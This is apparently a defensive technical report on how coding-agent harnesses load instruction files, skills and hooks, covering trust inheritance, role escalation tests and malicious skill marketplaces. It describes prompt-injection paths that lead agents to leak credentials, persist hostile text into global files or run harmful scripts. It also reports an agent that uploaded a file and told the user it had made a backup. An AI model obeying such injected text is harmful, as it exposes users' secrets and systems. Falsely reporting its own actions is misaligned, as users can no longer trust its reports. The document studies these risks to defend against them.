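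According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't follow links from CLAUDE.md or .claude/rules/ that point to a network path, so the linked instructions don't load. Paths that begin with \\wsl$ are exempt because they lead to a Linux system on the same computer. Anthropic documents no separate rule for an @ directive that names a network path directly.

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the harness reads the file. Suppose the harness resolves docs/notes.md and finds it inside the project. If another program then replaces it with a link to a private file, the harness opens the same path and reads the private file. An attacker needs a program that is already running on the computer and can write to the project, such as a build script, so the risk is smaller than with an ordinary link. But agents often run build scripts in the background, and subdirectory instructions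 can load mid-session, while such a script is running.

A second path check shortens the interval between checking and reading a file but doesn't eliminate it. It is better to open the file first, check where the opened file is, and read from that same open file. Linux can also combine checking and opening through its openat2 call, which has an option to refuse any path that leaves a given directory while it is being resolved. This option blocks escapes through ../ and symbolic links, but not through hard links.

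### Private files and what ignore files cover

A single include directive can send a file of passwords or access keys to the company that runs the model, as with the private file in the earlier example, even if the model makes no mistake. Once the keys are in the context, an attacker could also inject an instruction asking the model to copy them into a command.

Path containment protects private files in the home directory, but many developers keep a project's credentials in a .env file at the top of the project. Git usually ignores this file, so it stays on the developer's computer and a reviewer looking at the repository online won't see it. Every tool in the first table treats the file as inside the boundary. Claude Code wouldn't show its dialog for an include of this file, because the file isn't external.

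Ignore files are supposed to cover this gap by listing files that an agent should not access, mostly in the format of Git's .gitignore. They may not block an include if the harness applies them only to the agent's tools, because the import code may read files without using those tools.

Kiro has the clearest rule, which is that the session's read permissions and ignore rules also apply to file references in its instruction files. Its ignore file, .kiroignore, is meant to exclude credentials, among other things. Roo Code, another coding agent, applies .rooignore both to its tools and to files that a user mentions with @ in the chat. It also prevents the agent from changing the ignore file, so an agent that has read hostile text can't give itself access by editing it.

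In Gemini CLI, whether .geminiignore protects a file depends on how the file is loaded. Google's *Ignoring Files* explains that .geminiignore excludes files from the tools that support it. In Hutchison's version, the harness applies the ignore rules when it searches for GEMINI.md files but doesn't pass them to the import code. An include of .env would therefore load the file even if the user had listed it in .geminiignore and reasonably believed it was excluded.

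According to goose's documentation, the .gooseignore file restricts only the Developer extension's tools, so other extensions can still read the listed files. Hints files also depend on the Developer extension, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether an @ include in a hints file obeys the ignore rules.

Users can also lose goose's default protection by accident. If there is no ignore file, goose blocks .env files and any file named "secrets" with an extension. These defaults no longer apply once a global or local .gooseignore exists. A user who creates one just to exclude large PDF files exposes .env files unless they add the default patterns by hand.

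A project can also supply a .gooseignore file, and goose reads its patterns after the user's, so the project can reopen files that the user's global list blocks. This is useful for harmless exceptions such as .env.example, but it also lets whoever writes the project's file override the user whose files the global list protects. An older version of goose's documentation described the two lists as combined restrictions. It also described .gitignore as a fallback for projects without their own .gooseignore, which would have covered .env in most projects. The newer page does not mention that fallback.

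Docker's *Ignoring files* describes a more thorough version for Docker's own agents. Files listed in .agentsignore disappear from directory listings and searches, and the agent's attempts to read or change them fail. But the filesystem toolset applies the list, so a shell command may still reach those files. Docker also uses a different parser from Git's, so a list copied from .gitignore needs testing.

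An agent may be able to read private files even if its harness has no include directives. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, reports that in April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on the computer, whatever the configuration. OpenAI's documentation, however, described limits on what it could read as configurable. A user who depends on such a setting should test it with a dummy file. Keeping real credentials off any computer or account where the agent runs is safer still.

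## How trust passes along a chain of inclusions

When a harness follows an include directive, it usually gives the included text the same authority as the file that named it, whoever wrote the text. In the invented charts project, CLAUDE.md includes docs/style.md, which includes the charts publisher's notes, so in Claude Code the publisher writes with the user's authority. The maintainers accepted a style guide, and its author wanted the notes at hand. The harness combined these two choices and gave the publisher authority that nobody had decided to grant.

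### The role of the starting file

The message role of the starting file sets the authority of every file below it in the include tree. Li and colleagues recorded the roles of instruction and memory files in eleven harnesses. The table gives the versions they tested.

| Harness and version | Project's files | User's own files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.88 | user | user |
| Codex 0.120.0 | user | developer, for a summary of its memory |
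| Gemini CLI 0.39.0 | system, or user in its just-in-time mode | system in most cases |
| Qwen Code 0.14.4 | system | system |
| goose 1.30.0 | system | system |
| Cline 3.77.0 | system | system |
| Kimi CLI 1.33.0 | system | none listed |
| OpenClaw 2026.4.12 | system, but user for dated memory notes | none listed |
| Hermes Agent 0.9.0 | system | system |
| OpenCode 1.4.3 | system or developer | system or developer |
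| Pi-mono 0.67.68 | system or developer | system or developer |

For OpenCode and Pi-mono, Li and colleagues give the role as system in one place and developer in another. Both rank above the user.

Of the four harnesses found to have include directives, only Claude Code puts project files in the user role by default. In Qwen Code, goose and, normally, Gemini CLI, the publisher's sentence would arrive as part of a system message. A model that follows OpenAI's ranking of roles would give that sentence priority over the user's request. Google publishes no explicit ranking for Gemini, so the effect there is less certain.

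Roles can also differ within a single harness. Codex gives AGENTS.md the user role, but it gives the names and descriptions of a project's skills (folders of instructions for particular tasks) the developer role, which ranks higher according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A contributor can therefore gain more authority by writing a skill than by editing AGENTS.md.

Claude Code users can't give their own rules priority over a project's by writing them in ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, because that file has the same role as the project's file. The --append-system-prompt launch option adds instructions to the system prompt, but users have to pass it at each launch, so it suits scripts better than everyday use.

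### Three rules for an include tree

A harness could give every included file the same authority as the file that includes it, as current tools do. It could lower the whole session to the trust level of the least trusted file it has loaded. Or it could label each file with its own trust level and keep those labels in the context.

Let a(f) be the trust that the author of file f deserves, and r the trust that comes with the starting file's role. The trust t(f) that the text of f receives is then:

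```
inheritance:       t(f) = r
lowest trust:      t(f) = the smallest a(g) of all files g loaded so far
separate labels:   t(f) = a(f)
```

Suppose the user gives their own text level 4, the maintainers' text level 3, the outside contributor's level 2 and the charts publisher's level 1. The four files load in this order:

| File | Author's level | Inheritance | Lowest trust, once the file has loaded | Separate labels |
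|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| docs/style.md | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| vendor/charts/NOTES.md | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ~/team/review.md | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Under the inheritance rule, even CLAUDE.md gets more trust than the people who wrote it are given, because the harness sends it in the user role. Under the lowest-trust rule, the user's own checklist ends up at level 1 because the model reads it in the same context as the publisher's notes.

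Inheritance is convenient because every guide works as its author intended and the harness doesn't need to find out who wrote what. But the tree is only as safe as its least careful author, because anyone who takes over one author's account can write with the user's authority. If each of 20 authors independently has a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

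One could object that the style guide deserves level 3 because the maintainers read it before merging it. Teams treat ordinary code this way, and it seems reasonable for a short file of rules. The argument is harder to defend for the notes, which came in with a whole charts library, because only a careful team would read a library's notes line by line at every upgrade.

### The lowest-trust rule and Biba's model

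The lowest-trust rule comes from *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report Kenneth Biba wrote at MITRE for the US Air Force. Military computers already had formal rules against disclosing secrets. Biba proposed similar rules against improper changes to programs and data, and gave each running program and each file an integrity level.

Under what Biba called the low-water mark policy, a program's level falls whenever it reads something less trusted:

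i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

The program may change a file or call another program only if the target's level is no higher than its own (for a file, i(o) ≤ i(s)). When a program reads a file, its level drops to the file's level if that is lower, and it can then write only to files at or below its new level. So if information passes from one file to another, through any number of programs, the last file's level can't be higher than the first's.

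In the charts project, a session that started at the user's level 4 would drop to level 1 once the include tree had loaded. If the source code has level 3, the agent couldn't fix even a small bug in it for the user. MITRE concedes that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program can lock itself out of files it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. Restarting wouldn't help here, because the harness would load the same notes again at launch, so the user would have to remove the include.

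The rule would also cover files the agent reads without including them. A coding agent constantly reads library source code, so nearly every session would soon be at the bottom level. A harness could apply the rule only to files it loads as instructions, but it would then miss a hostile comment in the code.

An agent's trust level never rises again during a session, even if someone deletes the file that lowered it. When a user removes every AGENTS.md during an OpenCode session, the harness sends the model a message that the earlier instructions no longer apply, but the model has already read them and may have acted on them. Having a second agent read the notes and send back a summary wouldn't help either. The second agent would be at level 1 when it wrote the summary, so reading the summary would lower the main agent to level 1 too.

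Biba also described a strict integrity policy, which forbids a program to read anything below its own level. If the user started the session at level 3, the harness would load CLAUDE.md and the user's checklist, but refuse the style guide and with it the notes. The agent could still change the source code. This seems the most workable form of Biba's model for include directives, provided the project can do without the refused files. The policy would still need a separate rule for material the agent reads with its tools.

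The same report describes a counterpart to inheritance, Biba's ring policy, which lets a program read anything and keep its level but requires it to check what it reads before acting on it. Biba expected someone to verify that the program did this properly. Nobody can verify that for a language model, because it has no firm distinction between instructions and data.

MITRE points out that all of these policies depend on someone assigning the levels correctly. A harness that assigned level 3 to everything in the repository would apply the lowest-trust rule correctly and still admit the publisher's notes.

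### Separate labels keep more of the tree usable

With separate labels, all four files stay in the context and the session keeps its permissions. The model could use the notes to learn how the chart functions work but ignore a line in them that contradicted the maintainers' rule about running the tests.

To label a file with a trust level, the harness needs to establish who wrote it. Git records who last changed each line, but if a maintainer copies in a library, Git attributes all of it to the maintainer. A more realistic scheme would assign trust levels to folders, with vendor/ lowest, and let the maintainers raise the level of a file they have reviewed.

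Message roles don't offer enough labels either. OpenAI's interface has five roles, while Anthropic's has two, user and assistant, with separate places for system text and tool results. The harness could put the notes in a tool result, but OpenAI's ranking would then give their instructions no authority, and the contributor included the notes so that the model would follow them. "Use version 3 of the chart functions" would be information rather than a rule. The maintainers could restore some of the authority by writing in CLAUDE.md that the notes apply only to the use of charts.

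The harness would also have to preserve each label during compaction, since a summary of four files could easily mix their contents. The labels also work only if the model follows them, so this rule's value depends on how strongly included text steers a model.

### Escalation to a higher role or a wider scope

Biba's levels describe how much one trusts a file. Li and colleagues model something that is easier to observe, namely where the harness puts each text and how long it stays there. They describe each context source as

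S = (s, ρ, σ)

where s is its content, ρ its message role and σ its scope. There are three scopes. A text can apply to one session, to one project or to all of a user's projects, and a wider scope counts as more powerful.

Suppose an attacker controls source j, and similar content later appears in source k. Li and colleagues call this a message-role escalation if ρⱼ < ρₖ and a cross-scope escalation if σⱼ < σₖ. Both can happen at once, for example when an agent copies a sentence from a web page into a memory file. The sentence had the low tool role and would have disappeared at the end of the session, but in the memory file it has a higher role and returns in later sessions.

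They list recursive importing among 16 attack methods and discuss it only briefly, noting that one line added to an existing instruction file can bring in text from many others. Under the model, that line matters because it can raise the role and scope of the text it includes. If the agent opened the charts publisher's notes with a tool, their text would have the tool role and session scope. Because docs/style.md includes them, they have the user role and project scope in Claude Code. The harness repeats this escalation at every launch, even though no attack has taken place.

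### Tests on twelve harnesses

To see how common such escalations are, Li and colleagues built a tool called CORA and ran it on twelve harnesses. A language model first searched each harness's source code for anything that could enter the context. CORA then put a random string into each of these sources, launched the harness and looked for the string in the request to the model. It took the source's role from the message that contained the string. To determine the scope, CORA launched the harness twice in the same project and once in another folder. A string that appeared all three times had user scope.

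The search found 463 sources. CORA set aside 161, mostly because nobody could put free text into them, and couldn't set up a working test for another 20. It verified the remaining 282. The search was fairly thorough, finding 28 of the 30 sources that the researchers had identified by hand in Codex and 38 of 42 in Gemini CLI.

Harness developers put 183 of the verified sources (65%) in the system role, which has the most authority, and put 60 in the user role, 9 in the assistant role and 30 in the tool role. Only 68 were instruction or memory files. The others included settings, descriptions of skills and tools, and details such as folder names.

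CORA paired each source with every other source that had a higher role or wider scope. That gave 1,761 candidate paths, of which 940 raised only the role, 640 only the scope and 181 both. It tested each path in two rounds. In round one, the lower source contained an instruction to copy some text into the higher one, and CORA checked whether the agent did so. It then deleted the original instruction but kept the changed file. In round two, it gave the agent an unrelated task, such as summarising the project's structure.

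A path counted as "loaded" if the copied text reached the higher source, and as "verified" if the agent also followed the instructions in the text. These instructions were always harmless, such as adding a tag to its answer.

| Model | Loaded, of 1,761 | Verified, of 1,761 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,315 (75%) | 1,034 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1,284 (73%) | 1,028 (58%) |

With GPT-5.5, the agent obeyed the text in 79% of the cases where the text reached it. The larger model was hardly any safer overall. Results differed more between models in Claude Code, where Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed on 31 of 51 paths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 and GPT-5.4 mini on 49.

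Li and colleagues consider these numbers a lower bound on the paths, because CORA used a simple template and a human attacker could word the text more cleverly. Some paths failed only because the source was too short for a full sentence or because the higher source needed a setting that was switched off. The researchers treat the verified counts as a reference rather than a measure of how exploitable a harness is, since whether the text is obeyed depends on the model, the task and the text's position.

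The 59% doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, because each test began with hostile text already in the lower source. A harness with many sources also produces far more pairs; OpenClaw alone accounts for 468 of the paths, and Qwen Code for 55. The counts don't separate paths that involve include directives from those that don't. Since the tests, the developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions that address the reported problems, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the percentages may well be different now. The way harnesses assign roles is a design choice and is likely to last longer.

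### When a user's own file includes a project file

A user-level file can also widen the scope of a project's text by including it. Suppose the user adds a line to ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md that includes the charts project's style guide. Claude Code then loads the contributor's rules, along with the publisher's notes, in every project on the computer.

Claude Code doesn't ask for approval here because the user wrote the global file, but the user didn't write the style guide it includes. If the maintainers added a sentence to the guide, then once the user downloaded the change, the agent would read that sentence in all the user's other work, including projects that have nothing to do with charts.

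Copying the few useful rules into the global file would be safer because the copy won't update automatically. Cowork's stricter rule for global files avoids much of the problem.

### When an agent writes a file that later loads

An agent can also raise the authority of someone else's text by writing it into an included file. Suppose a web page the agent reads while working on the charts project leads it to add a line to docs/style.md. In the next session, that line has the user's authority and nothing connects it to the page. The user may notice the line when reviewing changes before a commit. If the agent wrote to ~/team/review.md instead, the change wouldn't appear in the project's Git history. Zarzycki's figures on signed changes indicate that agents routinely edit such files.

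In one of Li and colleagues' staged attacks, a user checked the obvious instruction files of an unfamiliar project before running Gemini CLI on it in a sandbox. The harness also loaded an instruction file from deep in the folder tree. That file led the agent to save text to the user's global GEMINI.md, outside the project, and Gemini CLI then loaded the text in the user's other projects. Deleting the original project wouldn't have removed it.

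In another of their attacks, a maintainer asked Cline to check a bug report and to print any prompt injection instead of following it. The model recognised the injection and printed it. But Cline found tool calls by looking for tags in the model's text, so it treated the printed copy as a command and wrote a rules file, which it loads in the system role. Better model training wouldn't have prevented this, because the mistake was in the harness.

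The low-water mark policy would block both attacks, because an agent that had read level 1 text couldn't write to a file at a higher level. If that is too restrictive, MITRE's report also describes an auditing version that blocks nothing but tracks a "current corruption level" for each program and file. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, when a program reads a file, the program's level falls to the lower of the two levels, min(i(s), i(o)), and when it changes a file, the file's level falls to that minimum.

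A harness could keep such a record for the notes that agents write for themselves. In Claude Code, these notes already have a header that can hold the kind of note and the time of the last change, but Anthropic documents no field for the information's source. With a corruption level in the header, the harness could warn the user that a note dates from a session in which Claude had read text from an unknown website. The levels only ever fall, so most notes would probably have the lowest level after some months. Someone would have to read them now and then and reset the levels of the ones that were fine.

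### Import rules in Dhall and Pkl

The configuration language Dhall lets a program import files from the disk or from a web address, but a non-local import may not reference a local one. Files on the disk and addresses on the user's own computer count as local, and everything else is non-local.

According to the documentation, the rule exists because two people who load the same address should get the same result. A comment in Dhall's test suite gives a security reason as well. Without the rule, a remote file could import an environment variable, which often holds a password or access key, and send it out in the header of a web request. Relative paths don't get around the rule. Ramcke notes in *Preparing Dhall.Import for "Semi-semantic" caching* that ./a.dhall inside a remote file may refer to a file on the same server.

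Pkl is a configuration language from Apple. Its *Threat Model*, last edited in June 2026, states the more general principle that a module can't give another module more trust than it has itself. Users set lists of permitted modules and resources before a program runs, and the lists apply to everything the program imports, directly or through other files. A module from the web can read local files only if the user's lists permit it.

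Agent harnesses could adopt Dhall's rule against leaks fairly easily. Copilot CLI's limits on include paths already come close to it. A harness could go further and stop files under vendor/ from including anything outside that folder. The publisher's notes then couldn't pull in the .env file at the top of the charts project, which ordinary path checks would allow. The maintainers' include of ~/team/review.md would also stop working. The user would have to move that include to ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, where it would apply to every project.

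The rule does very little against hostile text, because it permits includes in the dangerous direction. A local Dhall file may import a remote one, just as the contributor's style guide includes the publisher's notes. This is fairly safe in Dhall, where the imported file only supplies a value for the program to use, but a model may act on the sentences in the notes. Even if the harness refused to let the notes include .env, the model could still follow an instruction in them to open it with a tool. Pkl's approach suggests setting one list of readable files before the session starts and applying it to both includes and tools, which would be a partial answer. Among the agents, Kiro comes closest to this, because its read permissions also cover the file references in its instruction files.

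## When an included file leads to running code

Hostile text in an included file does nothing until the model acts on it. Suppose the charts publisher's NOTES.md contains an instruction to run a setup script. The harness adds the instruction to the context, the model decides whether to request the command, and the harness checks any request against the user's permission rules. Some files, however, contain commands that the harness runs itself. The model's training can't protect against these, because the command can finish before the model reads anything.

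Claude Code's command placeholders work in skills and in custom commands, which are saved prompts that a user starts by typing a slash and a name. Anthropic documents no such feature for CLAUDE.md, so a placeholder in an included file such as docs/style.md should reach the model as plain text. But the charts library could contain a skill as well as notes. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, as of August 2026, the skills in a subfolder become available when Claude first reads or edits a file there. If the library's publisher put a skill in vendor/charts/.claude/skills/, Claude could use it after opening any of the library's files.

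### Commands that run before the model reads the text

One of Anthropic's example skills summarises the user's uncommitted changes. It contains this line:

```
!`git diff HEAD`
```

When the user types the skill's name, or Claude chooses the skill because its description fits the request, Claude Code runs the command and replaces the line with the output. Claude receives the list of changes but not the command that produced it.

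Claude Code searches the file for placeholders only once. If a command's output contains another placeholder, Claude Code leaves it as text, so a stranger whose words appear in the output can't use them to start a second command. But those words still become part of the skill. Another of Anthropic's examples inserts the comments on a pull request, so anyone who can comment can add text that the model will read. Anthropic runs that skill in a separate agent with read-only tools, which limits the damage a malicious comment can do.

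The command runs under the user's account. Anthropic says it runs immediately and mentions no confirmation step, so users should test their own version with a harmless command. Gemini CLI has a similar placeholder for custom commands, and according to Google's *Custom commands* (undated), the CLI prompts the user to confirm before running the command.

Claude Code users can turn placeholders off by setting disableSkillShellExecution to true. Claude Code then inserts a short notice instead of running the command. The skill can still include written instructions for Claude to run the same command, but that request goes through the permission rules.

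### Hooks, tool servers and environment files

A hook definition specifies a command and the event that triggers it, so it is code even when it is stored in a settings file. In Claude Code, the header of a SKILL.md file can also define hooks, which apply only while the skill is active.

A tool server is a program that gives the agent extra tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A project can define the command that starts the server. The harness runs that command to get the server's list of tools, before the model calls any of them.

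A project's .env file can hold service addresses as well as passwords. The file contains no commands, but a changed address can send a program's traffic to someone else's server. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, since fixed, in which a project's configuration could redirect all requests meant for the model, along with the user's access token.

Hooks and local tool servers have the full permissions of the user's account unless a sandbox limits them. The harness's permission rules apply to the model's tool calls and don't control what a hook or server does once it is running.

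| Feature | What triggers it | How to keep a project's version off |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in Claude Code, August 2026 | the user or Claude invokes the skill | disableSkillShellExecution |
| Placeholder in Gemini CLI, undated | the user runs the custom command and confirms | mark the folder as untrusted |
| Hook | the event in its definition | Claude Code: refuse workspace trust; Gemini CLI: mark the folder as untrusted |
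| Tool server | the harness connects to the servers in its configuration | the same |
| Environment file in Gemini CLI, undated | the CLI loads the project's configuration | mark the folder as untrusted |

In Gemini CLI, marking a folder as untrusted works only if the user has turned on `security.folderTrust.enabled`, which is off by default according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Once it is on, the CLI ignores an untrusted project's settings and .env files and doesn't connect to any tool servers. It also stops loading custom commands, including the user's own. In headless mode, the CLI exits with an error in an untrusted folder unless someone has told it to skip the check.

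Claude Code can also load a skill folder as a plugin, a package that may contain hooks and tool servers. If the skill is in a project, the user must first accept workspace trust. Anthropic states this condition only for projects, so a downloaded skill in the user's personal folder can presumably load as a plugin without it.

### A skill loads in stages

As Li and colleagues explain, a harness first loads only each skill's name and short description. Claude Code truncates the description at 1,536 characters. The body of SKILL.md enters the context when the user or the model chooses the skill, and in Claude Code it stays there for the rest of the session. The model may then open reference files or run scripts that the body names. Anthropic labels the script in its example folder "executed, not loaded" because the model normally sees the script's output and not its source.

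This keeps the context small, because a user with fifty skills has fifty descriptions loaded instead of fifty manuals. But it also means that much of a skill's effect comes from files other than SKILL.md. The table shows what the charts publisher's skill could contain.

| Part of the skill | When it takes effect | What someone who reads only SKILL.md sees |
|---|---|---|
| description | at launch, or when Claude first works in the subfolder | all of it |
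| body of SKILL.md | when the user or Claude chooses the skill | all of it |
| reference.md | when Claude opens it | its name |
| scripts/draw.py | when Claude runs it | its name |
| packages that draw.py installs | when the script runs | nothing |
| hooks and tool servers in plugin files | after the plugin loads | nothing |

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at the security company Cato Networks built a skill that offered to make GIF images. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent. The model did not receive the script's source code, so it had no basis for objecting.

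A clean script can also install something harmful later. If it names a package without fixing the version, it may install whatever version is newest on the day it runs. The security company SafeDep demonstrated this in January 2026 with Python scripts that list their own packages. A reviewer can't find the harmful version if nobody has published it yet. Script authors can easily prevent this by fixing the version of every package.

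According to Anthropic, the `allowed-tools` field in SKILL.md's header lists tools that Claude may use without asking during the current turn. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* treats the field as a limit, but all other tools remain available. An author can list the skill's own script there so that it runs without a prompt. For project skills, the field takes effect only after the user accepts workspace trust.

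Users may also load a skill without meaning to. A project skill called code-review replaces Claude Code's built-in command of that name, so a user who types the command gets the project's version. The --add-dir flag normally gives Claude access to a folder's files without loading its instructions, but Claude Code does load the folder's skills.

### How many public skills are harmful

Surveys of public skill collections give very different numbers, partly because some count weaknesses and others count attacks. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers 31,132 skills downloaded from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed automatically with the help of a language model. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), that survey found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit,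 and the skill's author may have meant no harm. The survey left out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and some of the worst skills may have been among them.

Deliberate attacks are much rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) checked those 157 by hand in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and judged only 95 malicious, 34 benign and the rest risky or unclear. Counting only those 95 would lower the share to 0.10%.

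The security company Snyk found a higher share in February 2026. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, scanned 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub, the public collection for the agent OpenClaw. Their scanner, which combines fixed rules with language models, found a critical problem in 13.4% of the skills. They confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious, but didn't have time to check everything the scanner flagged.

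A few prolific attackers can change these shares a lot. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026, 677 of them from a single account. Many such skills are copies. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 real-world malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 193 remained.

Popularity is weak evidence of safety. In February, Snyk's scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another site, skills.sh. Yet in July a malicious skill spread through the same site and reached more than 1.7 million installations. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of being told, but they couldn't remove the copies on users' computers, because an installed skill is a folder of files with no recall mechanism.

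### How well scanners detect bad skills

Several skill collections scan the skills people upload. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review, performed best overall. With the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. None of the collections in the study uses it. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

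Even 6.3% is a lot when almost all skills are harmless. If a share p of skills is malicious, and a scanner catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

malicious share of flagged skills = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 1.9% of all skills are malicious, which is Snyk's figure, a scanner with skill-vetter's detection and false-alarm rates would be right about only 22% of the skills it flags. If 0.16% are malicious, it would be right about roughly 2%. A collection could have people check the flagged skills, but users who mostly see false alarms will probably learn to ignore the warnings. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, one of the scanners on ClawHub, advises against installing 45.8% of the skills there.

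Many of the false alarms in the test came from normal behaviour. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it. Scanners that use a language model missed malicious skills 1,243 times, and in 934 cases (75%) the scanner had detected the problem but rated it too low or dismissed it. Better prompts may prevent some of these errors. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt and improved its average score in eight of nine settings.

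Results also depend heavily on the test. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), and Yang and colleagues all evaluate Cisco's scanner. The table compares the scanner's results when it runs without a language model.

| Test | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousSkillBench, random sample | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 36.1% | 12.0% |
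| The Devil Wears Markdown | 91% | 55% |

The tests used different skills and different warning thresholds, and a lower threshold raises both the share of malicious skills caught and the share of benign skills flagged. A developer's own figures can also be too optimistic. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), the scanner SkillFortify caught 92.6% of malicious skills with no false alarms, but the examples were artificial. In MaliciousSkillBench, it caught 55% of a random sample of malicious skills and flagged 42% of the benign ones.

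Running several scanners doesn't settle whether a skill is safe, because they rarely agree. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), three scanners together flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by just one scanner and only 468 by all three. They disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which checks for known malware, flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%.

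### Skills that change after review

A scanner can check only the files it receives, and some skills load their instructions from elsewhere. In June 2026, the company Air Security submitted a skill to a community repository. After the maintainers reviewed and merged it, the company advertised it on Instagram. The skill itself contained nothing harmful but directed agents to a web page that the company controlled. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the company changed this page after the scanners had cleared the skill, and that the company reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this number comes only from the company.

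Some developers build remote updates into their skills openly. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, has the agent check for a new version every few hours and download it to replace the old one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this would let the site's operator send instructions to the agents of 1.5 million users.

Links to outside material are common, though most are probably harmless. The security company PromptArmor found an outside package or web address in 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills. Air Security counted only outside sources of instructions that might change without notice, and found them in 17,822 of 142,836 skills (12.5%). Keeping a local copy of the text avoids such changes, as it does for web addresses in OpenCode's list.

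A skill can also change its own code without fetching anything. In *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) left the scripts of real skills untouched and added text to SKILL.md that led the agent to rewrite them during the task. They tried twelve kinds of harm on up to 300 skills. They counted a trial as a success only if the rewritten script had the harmful effect when they reran it in a sandbox. Average success ranged from 18.7% with the small model Qwen3-8B to 43.7% with GPT-5. The average with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 19.0%, but rates varied between 0% for sending data to a remote server and 82% for slowing the program down.

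A reviewer who read only the scripts would have approved all of these skills. Chen and colleagues' best defence was to make the skill's folder read-only and block attempts to copy its code. This cut the attack's success rate with Qwen3.6-35B from 41.6% to zero, and all 300 harmless skills still completed their tasks. Telling the model not to modify skills only reduced the rate to 21.4%. However, they tested the read-only folder against the original attack, and an agent might still follow a request to write a new script somewhere else.

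### Why keep these features

Scripts and hooks have advantages over written instructions. A script that calculates a chart's totals does it the same way every time, while a model working from a description may not. Developers can also test a script and see what changed between versions. A placeholder gives the model the project's actual state, so it doesn't have to guess or take an extra step to find out.

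*Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends skills for procedures that need judgement and hooks for requirements that must hold every time. Using hooks this way can make an agent safer. Suppose the charts project has a hook that runs the security tests before each commit. If the publisher's notes contained an instruction to skip those tests, the hook would still run them, provided the agent couldn't edit it.

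The same guide advises treating a third-party skill as a software dependency, which means reading its scripts, reference files and linked pages as well as SKILL.md. That's a lot of work for a skill someone wants to try once, but reasonable for one a whole team uses every day.

Placeholders are harder to justify in downloaded skills, because the model could request the same command as an ordinary tool call, which the permission rules cover. Claude Code's setting for disabling placeholders also applies to a team's own project skills, but it exempts skills that an organisation distributes through its managed settings. A company could therefore disable placeholders everywhere else and use managed settings to distribute the few skills that need them, after someone has read the commands.

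## How strongly included text steers a model

In experiments, agents followed harmless rules in instruction files most of the time. They followed harmful ones anywhere from never to always, depending on the request, the model and the harness. Most of these experiments put the text directly in an instruction file or skill, not in a file that it includes. The results should largely carry over to included files, since current harnesses usually give included text the same role as the file that includes it.

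### Early tests on skills and rules files

Soon after Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) added a line to a PowerPoint skill published by the company, asking for a backup of each edited presentation (*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*). Claude Code uploaded the file to an outside server and told the user it had made a backup. The researchers gave no success rate, so the test shows only that this could happen.

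A month earlier, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested rules files, Cursor's name for instruction files, on a larger scale. They wrote 314 harmful requests, put each into an otherwise normal rules file and asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot to tidy up a project's code. Both editors could run commands without asking, and an attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the request. On one TypeScript project, the success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor with automatic model selection. In a smaller test with 20 requests, success depended heavily on how the request was framed. Two framings succeeded 17 and 19 times, and two others 0 times and once.

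In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 202 cases, each pairing a harmful instruction in a skill with an ordinary user task. They ran it in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and measured how often agents carried out the harmful instruction. Agents followed plainly harmful instructions, such as deleting every file, in 8.5% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Other instructions, such as making a backup, are harmful only in some circumstances. Without further guidance, agents followed those in 41.0% of runs with Haiku 4.5 and 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. A warning in the system prompt generally lowered the rates but didn't bring them to zero.

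### The same model can refuse one request and follow another

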